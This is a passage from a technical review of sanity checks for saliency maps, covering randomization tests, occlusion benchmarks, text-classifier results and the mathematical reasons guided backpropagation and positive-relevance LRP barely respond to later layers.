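Inception v3, the architecture that Adebayo and colleagues used for photographs, reached 52.2 percent on ImageNet with random weights. Cao and Wu conjecture that backgrounds have less texture than objects, and that ReLU units are more likely to switch off where there is little texture. In line with this, accuracy on the bird photographs fell to 22.6 percent when they replaced the random network's ReLU units with sigmoid units, which don't switch off.

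Yona and Greenfeld put their objection in the language of causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Their graph has four variables: the task T, meaning a distribution of images with their labels; the image X; the model M, trained or random; and the saliency map S. The map depends on the image and the model. The task affects the model, because the trained model learned from it, and it also affects the image, because the experimenter draws the test images from the same distribution. This opens a second connection between model and map, which runs from the model back to the task and from there through the image to the map. Causal theory calls it a back-door path, and it can distort an estimate of how much the model itself affects the map. The standard remedy is to compute the effect separately for each task and then average:

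Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × P(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is the model trained on task t and M′ is the random one. Adebayo and colleagues' test corresponds to a sum over natural tasks only. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason for this restriction, because a random network is most likely to respond to the right object on natural tasks anyway.

The graph doesn't quite justify the word "confounding", though. The back-door path runs through the image, and the parameter test blocks that path by always comparing two maps of the same image. But even without the graph, how much a map should change when a random network replaces a trained one depends on what the trained network had learned to do. If it had learned to look at the only object in the picture, the correct change may be small.

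### Tasks on which guided backpropagation changes

Yona and Greenfeld tried to separate the effect of the attribution method from that of the task. They built tasks in which a trained network should rely on a part of the input that a random network would not be expected to rely on. They tested the plain gradient and guided backpropagation because the two methods are closely related, but the gradient had passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests and guided backpropagation had failed them.

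In the simplest task, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability ½ and trained a network to say whether the digit was complete. Guided backpropagation maps for complete digits clearly differed between this network and a random one.

For another task they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained two networks on the same images, the first to name the digit and the second to name the addition. Both reached a test accuracy of 0.99. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and the maps for both networks differed from the random network's. This experiment is more convincing because the right answer is known and differs between two trained networks given the same image.

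The third task used ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Yona and Greenfeld placed two of them together in random order, one from a group of five classes such as espresso and banana, the other from a second group of five such as baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on these pairs until its test accuracy was around 0.77, compared with 0.2 for guessing among five classes. For an espresso next to a baboon, the maps from the fine-tuned network highlighted only the espresso. Maps from a random ResNet-18, and from the pretrained one before fine-tuning, highlighted both pictures. This again held for both methods.

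Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no grounds for preferring the gradient to guided backpropagation. They think a carefully run test may be too weak to separate existing methods, because too many pass, and suggest comparing methods task by task instead. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) adopts their reading, on which a failed test shows that the network's architecture is strong enough to produce maps that look like explanations for some pairs of method and task, but not that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

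### Whether a constructed task can clear a method

The experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They also support using the method in cases like the husky example, where a developer wants to know which of two separate things in a picture, the dog or the snow, the network relies on. In the paired pictures, guided backpropagation correctly identified which of two things mattered.

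Whether they clear the method for ordinary images is another matter. In the experiment with half-deleted digits, Yona and Greenfeld give the ordinary digit task and the constructed task equal probability. A complete digit is twice as likely under the ordinary task, which never deletes anything, so the formula weights the two differences by ⅔ and ⅓:

Λ(x) = ⅔ × (about zero) + ⅓ × (clearly not zero)

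The total is not zero, but the same would be true of any method that changes on at least one task in the mixture, barring an exact cancellation. The nonzero total is a fair answer to the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to the model. But Adebayo and colleagues' argument from invariances is about particular uses. A radiologist who works with one kind of X-ray needs a map that responds to the model on those X-rays, and an average that includes invented tasks is irrelevant to that need.

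The "about zero" is itself uncertain, because Yona and Greenfeld took it from Adebayo and colleagues' comparison of trained and random networks, which the bug in the original code had distorted. The insensitivity to the later layers survives the correction, but none of the constructed tasks tests it. The random networks differ from the trained ones in every layer, the two MNIST networks learned all their weights separately, and fine-tuning can change early layers as well as late ones. A method that used only the early layers could pass all three experiments if those layers had adapted to the task. The right test would randomize only the last layers of the espresso network and check whether the map still leaves out the baboon.

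The task also can't explain why two methods get different results on the same photographs with the same networks. If random and trained networks simply responded to the same object, the plain gradient should have stayed the same too. It may have changed partly because it is noisy, and a noisy map differs from any other map. Cao and Wu provide a cleaner comparison. Besides adding up the grids, they tried CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that weights each grid by the last layer's weights for a class. With random weights, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 52.9 to 33.8 percent, below that of a box around the whole image. So ordinary photographs can reveal that a network is random if the method uses the layer that distinguishes the classes.

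A good result on a constructed task also means less if the task is easy. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, trained networks on black images with up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. They chose the labels to control what a network had to rely on, and checked on new images that it did. In an easy setting, the answer is 1 whenever the large box is present. In a harder one, it is 1 only if both boxes are present, and the letter never matters. They scored ten methods by how well the highlighted region overlapped with the objects that mattered. Most methods did reasonably well on average in the easy settings, but in the harder settings none reached an overlap of 0.5, which Kim and colleagues call a lenient definition of correct. The maps in the harder settings also looked the same for networks that used different rules.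 All three of Yona and Greenfeld's tasks are closer to the easy kind, because a single object or region decides the answer.

Yona and Greenfeld also judged their maps by eye and give no similarity scores, although misleading appearances were what prompted the test in the first place. An earlier benchmark shows how to put numbers on such a comparison. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene on the same 100,000 images. Removing the objects reduced the object network to guessing and did the scene network no harm, so the object's pixels clearly matter more to one than to the other. Their model contrast score is

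MCS = G(object network) − G(scene network)

where G is the average score that a method gives to the object's pixels, after scaling every map to run from 0 to 1. A good method should have a high contrast. An edge detector would score exactly zero, because it draws the same map for both networks. The comparison needs no random network, so the worry that random networks already find objects doesn't arise. Yang and Kim found that the ranking of methods changed when they switched to other measures on the same data, for example one that compares the same region with and without the pasted object.

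On balance, Yona and Greenfeld show that a method's failure on one kind of image doesn't prove that it fails on every kind, and the same reasoning applies to success. Many researchers still judge the methods themselves by the original results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a checklist for reporting attributions, calls both randomization tests necessary but not sufficient, and lists the original failure of guided backpropagation in its comparison table.

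### Text, images and the choice of random weights

The results might depend on the type of data as well as the task. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared images with text. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to tell positive from negative movie reviews, and ran the cascade with integrated gradients. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. Integrated gradients gives each number a score, so they added up the scores to get one per token.

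On photographs, multiplying by the input had kept the object visible through the whole cascade. With text, however, the maps looked arbitrary as soon as the top layer was random, with or without the multiplication, and the median cosine similarity to the original was close to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues give two reasons: the numbers that represent a token have no visible structure comparable to the outline of a bird, and positive and negative scores cancel when summed. They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images.

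Part of this contrast comes from the measures, which were SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The signed rank correlation, the only measure applied to both, drops to around zero at the first step for text as it does for images, though with a wider spread. By that measure, integrated gradients is about equally sensitive for both types of data. The two do differ in how much of the input a person can still recognize in the map.

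Attribution methods can be insensitive to randomization on text tasks too. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested four pretrained language models on four datasets. They kept the pretrained part of each model and gave random weights only to the small classifier on top. For the gradient-based methods, they combined each token's scores into one number by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which removes the signs. To compare two explanations, they took the top quarter of the tokens in each and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. Unrelated explanations would overlap by about 14 percent on this measure. For comparison, they also trained a second classifier from a different random start, which nearly always made the same predictions as the first.

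| Average overlap of the top tokens | Two trained classifiers | Trained and random classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

With the plain gradient, the leading example of a method that passes randomization tests on images, an untrained classifier gives explanations as similar to the original as a properly trained one does. Only KernelSHAP, which removes groups of tokens and measures how the output changes instead of using gradients, clearly distinguishes the two classifiers.

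Kokhlikyan and colleagues had also started their cascade at the classifier on top, and saw the scores become unrelated immediately. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two studies treat signs differently. The gradient for a token passes through the same pretrained layers in both of Zafar and colleagues' models, and these layers may largely determine its size, while the classifier determines its direction, which is lost when only the gradient's length is used. This isn't certain, because the studies also differ in other ways, such as the similarity measure and the number of texts.

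Signed scores did worse on another test, however. Zafar and colleagues removed tokens in order of importance until the prediction changed, which should happen early if the scores are right. With BERT on movie reviews, it took 50 percent of the tokens when they ranked them by the length of the gradient, 62 percent when they used a signed score (the product of gradient and input, summed over each token), and 61 percent in random order. They therefore chose the unsigned scores, even though these had failed to detect a random classifier. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) repeated the comparison using a different attribution method, based on attention (the weights a language model uses to combine tokens), and got a different result. Its explanations overlapped by 41 to 56 percent between trained models but by only 12 to 28 percent with an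 untrained one.

The distribution from which the random weights are drawn can also affect the result, although Adebayo and colleagues saw no difference between the two they tried. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used Xavier initialization, a standard method that sets the spread of the weights according to the size of each layer. This made the Inception network's function much less smooth, so the gradients became noisier and the usual approximation of the integral in integrated gradients became less accurate. They measured this error by perturbing the input and comparing the actual change in output with the change predicted from the scores. The error rose from about 3 for the trained network to more than 12 million after three groups of layers were randomized, though the measure also grows with the size of the outputs, which may account for some of the rise. Part of the change in a map can therefore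 be numerical error, which makes a method look more sensitive than it is. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest using more steps in the integral or replacing the ReLU units with a smooth function.

Cao and Wu also found that the initialization method affects the result. Their random ResNet-50 located 48.2 percent of ImageNet objects with Kaiming initialization, which is designed for ReLU units, and 42.2 percent with Xavier initialization. A random vision transformer located 40.5 percent, hardly better than a box around the whole image. So the same attribution method could look worse on a convolutional network than on a transformer simply because the random convolutional network is better at finding objects.

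## The case for a yes-or-no check that cannot rank methods

Binder and colleagues take a third position on the parameter test. They agree with Adebayo and colleagues that randomizing a model's weights should change its predictions, and with them the explanations. But they deny that a method is better the more its maps change, and want researchers to use the test only to check whether randomization affects a method's maps at all. Most of the team had helped invent LRP, which ranks poorly when researchers use the test to compare methods.

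### Two tests that disagree

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two ways of evaluating maps. One of them, the occlusion test, alters the image instead of the network. The experimenter covers or blurs the highest-scoring regions and records how fast the network's confidence falls. It should fall quickly if the map correctly identifies what the network relies on.

They ran such a test on three ImageNet-trained networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, with 1,000 validation images. For each map, they replaced the 30 small regions with the highest average scores, one after another, with the same regions from a blurred copy of the image. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colors, so the result looks more like a normal photograph than an image with black squares does. They then ran the cascade on the same networks and compared the maps by SSIM.

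In the occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients by a wide margin. In the cascade, guided backpropagation and LRP did badly because their maps stayed similar as the model was randomized. The disagreement surprised Binder and colleagues, since one test randomizes the image and the other the model, and a map should depend on both. They blame the randomization test, partly for how it measures similarity and partly for what the network retains after randomization.

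### Noise lowers the similarity score

If two patches A and B vary independently, only C₂ remains in the numerator of SSIM's second factor, the one for contrast and structure. The brightness factor is never above 1, because 2μ_A μ_B cannot exceed μ_A² + μ_B². For unrelated patches, therefore,

|SSIM| ≤ C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and non-negative covariance, uncorrelated maps have the lowest expected score. This score is close to 0 if the patches have some contrast. C₂ is usually (0.03 × range)², or 0.0009 for scores between 0 and 1, so two uncorrelated patches with a standard deviation of 0.1 score at most 0.0009 / 0.0209, about 0.04. For nearly flat patches with a standard deviation of 0.01, the upper bound rises to 0.82, so it doesn't guarantee a low score for smooth maps.

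Pure noise is an extreme case, but a real method can get part of the same benefit. Suppose that a map consists of a fixed pattern with variance s, which doesn't depend on the weights at all, plus noise with variance n that is different for every network. The covariance of two such maps is s and the variance of each is s + n, so the structure factor is roughly

2s / (2s + 2n) = s / (s + n)

The similarity is 1 without noise and 0.1 with nine times as much noise as pattern, although the pattern does not depend on the network in either case. A low score can come from sensitivity to the weights or from noise, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

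Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, an effect called gradient shattering. Gradient times input has the same problem, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad have less of it because they average gradients. Binder and colleagues think shattering explains why some gradient methods get the best scores in the cascade. They warn that tuning a method to do well on the test may select for noisier maps.

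Switching to another measure doesn't help. In their supplement, Binder and colleagues prove that Spearman rank correlation has the same weakness, and so does the mean squared difference between maps when each is scaled to an average squared score of 1. That difference is 2 for unrelated maps with means near zero, and in their experiments it was close to 2 for the gradient and integrated gradients.

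Noise seems to account for only a small part of the gap between methods. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) averaged each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it, and randomized the layers from the input upward. With these changes, the gradient methods' maps stayed much more similar under randomization, while the results for guided backpropagation and one LRP variant hardly changed, which is the direction the theorem implies. But the largest SSIM gap between any two methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging may leave some noise in place, so the true share could be larger, but noise is unlikely to be the main reason guided backpropagation changes so little. Hedström and colleagues also point out that removing noise can distort the evaluation,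 since people who use the gradient in practice see the noisy map.

### What the lower layers ignore

The other arguments concern the network, whose lower layers, φ, keep their trained weights for most of the cascade. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the layers above φ can't either. A faithful method must therefore score that pixel near zero before and after randomization, so the two maps must agree there.

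Pixels that both maps ignore raise the similarity, as the black background does in MNIST. Two maps of absolute scores that agree only on an ignored 30 percent of a photograph have an expected rank correlation of 0.65. Binder and colleagues note that the problem is worst when the scores have no signs.

They illustrated the point with VGG-16. They kept the network as trained up to layer 12, gave the layers above it five different sets of random weights, and drew LRP maps for a tench (a fish), a golf ball and a church. The outline of the fish, the fingers holding it, the flagstick and the ball stood out in the maps before and after randomization. The lake, the skin and the grass stayed blank. The lake and the grass were already faint in maps that explained only the summed activity at layer 12, without any of the layers above.

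The argument holds for pixels that the lower layers ignore completely, but it only sets a minimum for the similarity. The upper layers determine which of the pixels φ responds to count toward "tench" and which toward "golf ball", so new weights there should redistribute those scores. The VGG-16 maps can't show whether LRP redistributes them enough, because LRP is one of the methods in dispute, and its maps would look much the same if its rules made it insensitive to the upper layers. The plain gradient is also zero for any pixel the network ignores, so the same minimum applies, yet its maps change far more.

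### Skip connections

In a ResNet, a skip connection adds a block's input x to the output of the block's layers, F(x; θ), giving y = x + F(x; θ). Randomizing the weights θ destroys the learned function F but leaves x unchanged.

Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34 and plotted all 1,000 logits before and after for three images. The old and new logits were clearly correlated. If a network's output hardly changes, its explanation shouldn't change much either. Treating the layers above the block as approximately linear, they split the network into a part that depends on the random weights and a part that doesn't:

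f(x; θ) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

If an attribution method explains a sum by adding up the explanations of its terms, the map of B, the term that randomization leaves unchanged, stays fixed. The LRP maps for a layer near the output fit this account. The part of the map that came through the layer's weights changed strongly but was weak to begin with, the part that came through the skip connection stayed the same, and the total barely changed. A method could get a lower similarity between the maps before and after randomization here only by leaving out B or adding noise, and either would make it less faithful.

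This is a convincing objection to randomizing one layer at a time, and it agrees with Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that networks with the same outputs get the same scores. It is much weaker against the cascade, which begins with the final classification layer, because no skip connection bypasses that layer. When Hedström and colleagues ran the cascade on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, randomizing one layer reduced accuracy to about 0.001, which is chance for a thousand classes. Moreover, researchers found guided backpropagation insensitive to the later layers of Inception v3 and VGG-16, which have no skip connections.

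### Strong activations tend to stay dominant

The last argument is statistical. Take a single unit just above the untouched layers and give it new weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its inputs are activations, none of them negative. Divide them into a large group L and a small group S, such that every activation in L is at least K times as big as any in S. Each group contributes a weighted sum to the unit:

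T_L = Σ wᵢxᵢ over L, T_S = Σ wᵢxᵢ over S

Both sums are normally distributed around zero, with variances proportional to the sums of the squared activations. The ratio of two such variables follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. Its scale is at most √(|S|/|L|) / K, where |S| and |L| are the numbers of activations in the groups. The probability that the ratio T_S / T_L is 1 or more is then at most

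P = ½ − (1/π) arctan(K √(|L|/|S|))

| Ratio K | Groups of equal size | Small group nine times as numerous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 25% |
| 10 | 3% | 9% |

These percentages are the chance that the small activations contribute at least as much as the large ones, given that the large group's contribution is positive. Without that condition, T_S exceeds T_L half the time, because T_L is often negative. Binder and colleagues state the theorem for the joint event 0 < T_L ≤ T_S, which has half the probability in the table, or about 5 percent for equal groups at a ratio of 3. For maps of absolute scores, the relevant probability is that the small group's contribution is larger in absolute size, which is twice the figure in the table.

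An experiment on the three networks from the occlusion test compared the strongest 5 to 15 percent of activations in each layer with the weakest 10 to 50 percent, and the resulting probabilities were low. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30 percent of the activations are zero and contribute nothing, whatever the weights.

The theorem covers activations in a single unit. To extend it to maps, Binder and colleagues show that gradient times input, one version of LRP and Shapley values (the game-theoretic scores that KernelSHAP approximates) all give larger scores to larger positive contributions to a unit. Regions with strong activations should therefore remain prominent under new upper layers. This fits the earlier finding that the bird stays visible in maps of gradient times input after the signs have become random.

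Guided backpropagation isn't on their list, and it doesn't have the property. At a single unit, its score depends on the weight, not the weight times the activation. An input with activation 10 and weight 1 contributes more than one with activation 1 and weight 2, but gets a lower score. So the theorem doesn't cover the method at the center of the dispute, and that method's backward rule needs a separate explanation.

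If the surviving activations keep maps alike, randomizing from the input upward should change the maps more, because it destroys those activations first. Hedström and colleagues tried both orders, and accuracy dropped to chance immediately in each. SSIM was lower with the upward order for every method, including guided backpropagation and LRP, but the methods' ranking changed only slightly. This is good evidence that intact lower layers raise similarity scores in general, but weak evidence that they explain the differences between methods.

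### How far to trust the occlusion test

The conflict counts against the randomization test only if occlusion measures the quality of maps well. Binder and colleagues concede that it is imperfect, since partly blurred images are implausible and different ways of altering an image give different results. But they argue that occlusion tests the trained network a user has, while the cascade tests networks that nobody would deploy. Their argument is reasonable for someone who wants a prediction explained, but a developer who compares a network before and after retraining needs to know whether the maps respond to new weights.

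Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the unnatural images affect accuracy. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. After they retrained the network on images altered in the same way, its accuracy reached 63.5 percent, which shows that most of the drop came from the images' unfamiliar look rather than from lost information.

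They then removed the pixels that each attribution method ranked highest and retrained the model again. If a method has found the important pixels, accuracy should be low.

| Accuracy after removing 90% of pixels and retraining | ImageNet | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
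| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |

Guided backpropagation comes last on ImageNet, which reverses the order from Binder and colleagues' occlusion test. On the food photographs it beats the gradient and integrated gradients but does worse than random removal. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar weakness on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Retrained networks lost no accuracy until 70 percent of the pixels chosen by guided backpropagation or integrated gradients were removed.

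Retraining, however, means evaluating a new network instead of the one that produced the maps. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) warns that this mismatch can make comparisons misleading. Hooker and colleagues also removed individual pixels, whereas Binder and colleagues blurred whole regions. A retrained network can often compensate for missing individual pixels by using the neighboring ones.

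Without retraining, the ranking depends on the details of the procedure. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review written largely by members of Binder's team, filled the removed pixels by inpainting, which guesses them from their surroundings. Integrated gradients then made the prediction fall fastest at first, ahead of LRP, but the fall later leveled off. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, found that the usual procedures often can't separate real maps from random ones. Deleting pixels failed on all four networks they tried, and blurring failed on at least one. One reason, according to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), is that the prediction decays partly because of how the removed pixels are distributed over the image, regardless of the information they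 carry.

A method could also do well on occlusion without explaining the decision. Many ImageNet photographs show one main object, and blurring its outlines and texture would hurt almost any classifier. A map that only reproduced the most striking parts of the input would highlight those regions, and theorists have linked guided backpropagation to this kind of input recovery. In Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, an edge filter that doesn't use the network beat all three attribution methods in the table. Binder and colleagues compared attribution methods only with one another, so we don't know whether an edge filter would also have matched guided backpropagation in their test. The conflict between the two tests is therefore weak evidence against randomization, and the arguments about noise and surviving layers don't depend on that conflict.

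### What a yes-or-no test can decide

Binder and colleagues object to using the similarity score to measure how good a method is. Noise lowers the score and structure that survives randomization raises it, by amounts that vary with the method and the architecture. They suggest refinements, but say that these would have to be fitted to each architecture. Until that is done, a change in the map shows that randomization had an effect, but the size of the change doesn't show how good the method is. Even a yes-or-no check needs a control for methods that use random sampling, such as SmoothGrad, because their maps differ slightly between runs on the same network.

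The 2022 preprint concludes that the score should not discriminate between two methods "that pass" the test. The version published in 2023 drops this condition and rules out discriminating between any methods. The earlier wording is more coherent, because a yes-or-no test does separate methods that pass from methods that fail.

Binder and colleagues give no threshold for passing. Hedström and colleagues count any change as a pass, so all ten attribution methods they tested pass, including guided backpropagation. The SSIM limit of 0.99 from *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* is nearly as easy to meet. So when the test is applied to a whole network, it excludes little more than edge detectors and other procedures that never use the weights.

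A yes-or-no check is more informative when applied to particular layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, by randomizing only the last three layers of VGG-16. The new maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the old ones and a HOG similarity of about 0.99. Intact lower layers can explain why some similarity remains, but not why the map stays practically the same when the class scores have become meaningless. SplitLRP therefore fails the check for these layers, which is enough to rule out using it to explain why the network preferred one class to another. By the same reasoning, the narrower case against guided backpropagation still stands.

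Researchers still treat the test's result as a matter of degree rather than as pass or fail. The two methods in *qZACH-ViT* whose cosine similarity stayed close to 1 after randomization had done well when parts of the image were perturbed, so *qZACH-ViT* treats those good results with caution. Binder and colleagues found the same conflict between randomization and perturbation tests.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomized a network in steps and compared the maps by rank correlation on 40 images of apple leaves.

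| Randomized part of the network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad "partly fails" and discounts its better score for locating diseased spots. Read as a yes-or-no check, the test shows that both methods depend on the weights. SmoothGrad also averages away noise that would otherwise have lowered its correlation, and the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.81 when more of the network was randomized, which is odd for a measure meant to track the loss of what the network had learned. SmoothGrad's weak response to the classifier is still a reason not to use it to explain why this network chose one disease over another, but it is little evidence about whether the method finds the diseased spots.

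## Why some methods barely change when later layers are randomized

Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP produce nearly the same map whether a network's last layers are trained or random. Their backward rules cause this, and theorists have explained much of it mathematically, but they disagree about what it means for users. Some conclude that the methods lose the information that ties a map to the network's decision. Others reply that the maps correctly show which information from the image the network uses, and that this needn't change when the last layers do.

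### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation on a random network approximately redraws the input. Their network has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a last layer that adds up the results with different weights for each class k:

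S_k(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼₖ ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the j-th small patch of the image and wᵢ the i-th filter, both written as lists of numbers. All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. On the way back, every unit that is on adds its filter to the map, multiplied by the signal that reaches the unit. The two methods therefore draw patch j as

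gradient: Σᵢ Vᵢⱼₖ × wᵢ × 1(wᵢ · yⱼ > 0)

guided backpropagation: Σᵢ max(Vᵢⱼₖ, 0) × wᵢ × 1(wᵢ · yⱼ > 0)

Take the filters alone. Let u be the patch scaled to length 1, and split each filter into a part t × u along the patch and a part at right angles to it. The filter responds to the patch exactly when t is positive, whatever the other part is. Among the responding filters, the parts at right angles point in all directions equally and cancel out, while the parts along the patch add up:

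E[w × 1(w · y > 0)] = E[max(t, 0)] × u = (c / √(2π)) × u ≈ 0.4c × u

So random filters that happen to respond to a patch average out to a picture of that patch. The backward signals V are independent of the filters, so their average simply multiplies this result:

gradient: E[V] × 0.4c × u = 0

guided backpropagation: E[max(V, 0)] × 0.4c × u = (c² / 2π) × u ≈ 0.16c² × u

In the gradient, about half of the responding filters have a negative sign and cancel the other half, which leaves noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so the picture of the patch remains. The overlapping patches then combine into the image. This result is the same for every class k because it no longer depends on k.

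The copy isn't exact, because u has length 1 for every patch. Nie and colleagues assume that all patches start with about the same length. Patch lengths vary in a real photograph, so patches with values near zero come out stronger in the map than they are in the image.

The derivation requires both that a unit is on and that its backward signal is positive. DeconvNet, an older method, keeps only positive backward signals, whether or not the unit was on. The average over all random filters is zero, so DeconvNet should produce noise on this network, and it does. If a max-pooling layer is added, DeconvNet also begins to redraw the image, because max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each small window, so the backward signal mostly reaches units that were on.

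The averages are only accurate with enough filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that the number needed grows as p/ε², where p is the number of weights in a filter and ε is the acceptable error. A 3 by 3 filter on a color image has 27 weights, and an error below 0.1 requires on the order of a thousand such filters. A fully connected network needs far more units, because each unit takes the whole image as input and so has 12,288 weights for a 64 by 64 pixel color image. In their experiments, such a network with 70,000 hidden units still reproduced a photograph of a cat less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

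Depth makes little difference in a random network because the signals propagated back to the first layer still behave roughly like independent normal variables. On a random VGG-16, guided backpropagation reproduced the photograph in fine detail, while the gradient was noise.

### What training adds

Trained filters point in only some directions. In the first layer, most of them respond to edges, so a patch without edges activates few units and fades from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more. Nie and colleagues traced this on VGG-16 by loading the trained weights up to a certain layer and leaving the rest random. More of the background disappeared as more convolutional layers received trained weights. Once the trained weights reached the last convolutional block, the map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random.

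They also randomized one layer at a time. Randomizing the first layer made the map blurry. Randomizing a middle layer left the map sharp but with much of the background, and randomizing a layer in the last convolutional block left it sharp with no background. The same dependence on early layers remained after other researchers corrected the bug in the original guided backpropagation results. The method also differs from an edge detector, which keeps background edges that guided backpropagation removes.

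Their explanation for the fully connected layers is less convincing than the theorem. They argue that explaining any single unit in the first of these layers would produce about the same map, F(x). The map for a class is a sum of these maps with non-negative weights, so it would also look like F(x), whatever the weights are. As evidence that the units' maps agree, they show that two randomly picked units have similar histograms of incoming weights. But two unrelated lists of random numbers can have the same histogram, so this doesn't establish that the maps agree. The experiment with partly trained networks is better evidence because it measures the effect directly.

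### The same map for a panda and a hat

If the upper layers hardly affect the map, it can't depend much on the class being explained. Nie and colleagues used the trained VGG-16 to compute maps for the top predicted class of the cat image and for several randomly chosen classes. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same.

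They then took 10,000 ImageNet images, picked two classes at random for each, and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, in both the trained network and a random one. The gradient's distance may partly be noise, since it was large even in the random network, which has learned nothing about classes, but noise can't explain the small distances for the other two methods.

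Another experiment used a photograph of a panda with a tiny perturbation calculated to mislead the network, and VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed, so nearly the same map would have been used to explain both "panda" and "busby".

### Why positive relevance loses the class

Guided backpropagation isn't the only method with this problem. A widely used version of LRP, called α1β0, passes down only positive relevance. If aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ its weight to unit j in the next layer, the rule is

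Rᵢ = Σⱼ [max(aᵢwᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(aₖwₖⱼ, 0)] × Rⱼ

Each unit divides its relevance among the inputs that contributed positively to it and gives none to those that contributed negatively. Excitation backpropagation follows the same rule, as does deep Taylor decomposition in layers that follow a ReLU. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) presents non-negative relevance at every layer as an intended property of its method.

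For a given image, the fractions in square brackets form one matrix per layer, and none of these matrices has a negative entry. The map is their product applied to the relevance r at the output:

R = Z₁Z₂ … Zₙ r

Sixt and colleagues proved that such a product approaches a matrix of rank one as layers are added, which means that all its columns point in the same direction. A rank-one matrix has the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are two fixed vectors, so

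Cr = (γ · r) × c

Whatever r is, the result is the same vector c multiplied by a number. The upper layers affect only this number, and scaling the map for display removes it.

The powers of A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] show how quickly this happens. We can measure the cosine of the angle between the matrix's two columns, which is 1 when they point the same way.

| Matrix | Columns | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
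| A | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| A² | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 40/41 ≈ 0.976 |
| A⁴ | (41, 40) and (40, 41) | 3280/3281 ≈ 0.9997 |

Suppose one class starts the backward pass with r = (1, 0) and another with r = (0, 1). After one layer their maps are (2, 1) and (1, 2), which rank the two pixels in opposite orders. After four layers they are (41, 40) and (40, 41), which would look the same in a picture. Each multiplication by A triples the component along (1, 1), which the two maps share, and leaves the component along (1, −1) unchanged. The difference between the maps, relative to their shared component, therefore shrinks to a third with every layer.

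Negative entries can prevent this collapse. The columns of B = [[1, −1], [1, 1]] are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are at right angles. Multiplying by B rotates a vector by 45 degrees and stretches it by √2, so the columns of every power of B are also at right angles, and the two classes stay distinct at any depth. The matrices in the ordinary gradient also contain negative entries, so their product need not collapse.

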